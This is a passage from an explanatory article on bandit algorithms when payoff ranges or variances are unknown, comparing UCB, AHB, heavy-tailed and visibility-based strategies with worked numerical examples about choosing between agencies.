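Assuming the wrong range can make results much worse. Hadiji and Stoltz simulated ten options, one with an average payoff of 0.6 and the others with 0.5, and ran each strategy 300 times for 100,000 choices. They multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 10. When UCB assumed far too large a range, it did no better than choosing at random, which gives a regret of about 9,000 at the original scale. When it assumed too small a range and payoffs were highly variable, its regret also grew in proportion to the number of choices. With less variable payoffs, assuming a tenth of the true range improved the results, but assuming a hundredth again gave very poor results.

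AHB was unaffected by the scale and had less regret than UCB, even when UCB was given the correct range. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns growth rates. After 100,000 choices, a strategy whose regret grows as √T can still have less regret than one whose regret grows as ln T. None of these simulations included a rare, very large payoff, so they tested sensitivity to the unit more than protection against outcomes not yet seen.

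### When payoffs have no ceiling

Hadiji and Stoltz assume that a highest payoff exists, but Genalti and Metelli (2026) drop that assumption in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*. In their main case, payoffs have a finite variance but nobody knows a bound on it. They measure worst-case regret relative to the payoffs' typical size (the square root of their average square) rather than their range.

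The hidden payoff then causes more trouble, because a payment of 2Δ/ε with probability ε extends the range to about 2Δ/ε but raises the typical size only to about 2Δ/√ε. This makes the worst-case guarantee much stricter, and the site must look for rarer payments. Repeating the calculation with the new limit gives ε = 64·Φ(T)²/T², so the site has to try the worse agency on the order of T²/Φ(T)² times. If Φ(T) were of order √T, this would be a fixed fraction of all its choices. The two guarantees grow at the same rate when both are of order T^(2/3).

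When T is a million choices, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. These are only growth rates, but they show how quickly the loss from not knowing a bound can increase.

Genalti and Metelli match the T^(2/3) rate, apart from logarithmic factors, with a simple strategy. The site tries all the agencies in rotation, picks the one that did best, and uses it from then on. With two agencies and a million customers, the trial period lasts about 13,300 customers. To compare the agencies, the site divides each one's commissions into 338 blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. One huge commission can distort only one block, so it can't decide the result.

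The same strategy still works if the variance is infinite, though less well. If the tail index is just above 1.5, regret grows no faster than about T^0.78, compared with T^0.75 for a strategy designed for that tail. Designing for the heavier tail when the variance is finite gives T^0.75 where T^0.67 was possible. In this comparison, wrongly assuming a finite variance raises the exponent less than wrongly preparing for a much heavier tail. As the index approaches 1, however, the exponent also approaches 1, and no strategy can guarantee that regret will grow more slowly than T for all such tails at once.

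### Visible tails

An extra assumption can restore the ln T rate. Do and Nguyen apply their limit on rare payoffs, which they call visibility, to the best option:

b ≤ a·√(p·v) whenever 0 < p ≤ q.

Here b is p times the amount by which payoffs with total probability p exceed the option's average, and v is (1 − p) times the variance of the remaining payoffs. The limit is measured in standard errors, so the site can estimate how optimistic to be from the spread of the payoffs it has seen. The other options only need to have a finite average.

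Any distribution that is symmetrical about its average and has a finite average meets the condition with q = 1/4 and a of about 1.22, even if its tails are very heavy. Every rare large gain is matched by an equally likely large loss, so the losses in the record indicate how large the missing gains could be. Payoffs that can't fall below zero often have no large losses to match their large gains. For Pareto tails with an index between 1.5 and 2, Do and Nguyen's proof requires a of about 48 and q = 1/2,313.

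Their strategy sets aside the payoffs furthest from each option's typical payoff, averages the rest, and adds a bonus proportional to 1 + a. If a worse option has standard deviation σ, the site tries it at most

ln T × [C₀ + (C₁·σ/Δ)²]

times, where C₀ depends on q and C₁ on a. A strategy that knew a bound on the variance would have the same growth rate. They also show that any strategy which keeps to a limit of this form has regret that grows as a power of T in some problem where the condition fails badly enough, so the condition isn't just a convenience of the proof.

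The guarantee is mainly about how the number of tries of a worse option grows with the number of choices. With a million choices, symmetrical payoffs and a gap equal to the standard deviation, the bound allows over a billion tries of a worse option, which is more than the total number of choices and so rules nothing out. With the Pareto constants, the strategy would need to try each option about 1.5 million times before it began to compare them. The strategy may well do better than the proof guarantees, but someone with a million customers can't rely on the theorem for that.

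Even a learner that really achieves a ln T rate can take a very long time to find the better option. Do and Nguyen describe an option that pays about 0.52 nine times out of ten but loses so much in the remaining cases that its average is −0.02. The alternative always pays 0. To discover that the alternative is better, a learner must see losses that have a probability of around 1 in 800,000. The learner does eventually discover that an option is overrated, but this may happen too late to be useful.

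The strategy needs to be given a and q for much the same reason that not knowing the range increases regret. Every distribution with a finite variance meets the condition if a is large enough and q is small enough. A strategy that achieved ln T regret for all of them without being given a and q would therefore achieve it for every bounded problem without the range, which Hadiji and Stoltz had already ruled out. The site can assume a larger a and a smaller q as time passes, and its regret then grows only slightly faster than ln T. But until the assumed values reach the true ones, it may choose the best option too rarely.

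### What to assume, and how to check it

A practitioner should look first for a ceiling set outside the payoffs, such as a cap in the agencies' contracts. This is more useful than any amount of data about the bottom of the range. Guessing the ceiling is riskier. With the UCB bonus, the number of tries grows with the square of the assumed range, so a guess ten times too high leads to 100 times as many tries. A guess that is too low can make the site abandon the better agency permanently.

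If there is no credible ceiling, assuming a finite variance is a reasonable starting point, with a trial period of order T^(2/3) and a median of block averages. A practitioner who wants to learn faster can add the visibility condition, but she should state a and q, because they reflect her judgement about events she has not seen. When the worst outcome is a death or a bankruptcy, low regret is the wrong goal, and she needs to limit the risk before experimenting.

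Some wrong assumptions about the range of outcomes are easy to detect. A single payoff above the assumed maximum shows that the maximum is wrong, and two payoffs 1.1 apart show that the range is wider than an assumed width of 1. If a buyer thinks she knows the distribution of prices and the first five she sees are all in its top fifth, either she is wrong or something with a probability of 1 in 3,125 has happened.

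The visibility condition allows a rougher check. After n tries, an event that has happened once has a probability of very roughly 1/n. Putting that into the condition gives

(largest payoff − average) / (s·√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the other payoffs. Suppose 400 commissions average £10 with a standard deviation of £5, except for one of £400. The ratio is 390/(5 × 20) = 3.9, well above the 1.22 that covers symmetrical payoffs. This is a warning and not a refutation, because the event could really have a probability of 1 in 4,000, in which case the ratio would be about 1.2. A second large commission would be much stronger evidence. It is also worth ranking the agencies again without the largest payoff. If the order changes, the decision rests on a single sale.

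Bahadur and Savage's theorem implies that no check can detect a payoff that hasn't occurred, so the site should keep trying the agency it has rejected. With two options and α = 1/2, AHB makes about 1.9% of its choices at random after 10,000 rounds and 0.19% after a million. Over a million customers, these random choices send about 1,860 people to the rejected agency. That gives the site an 84% chance of seeing a payoff that occurs once in 1,000 sales, but only about a 0.2% chance of seeing one that occurs once in a million.
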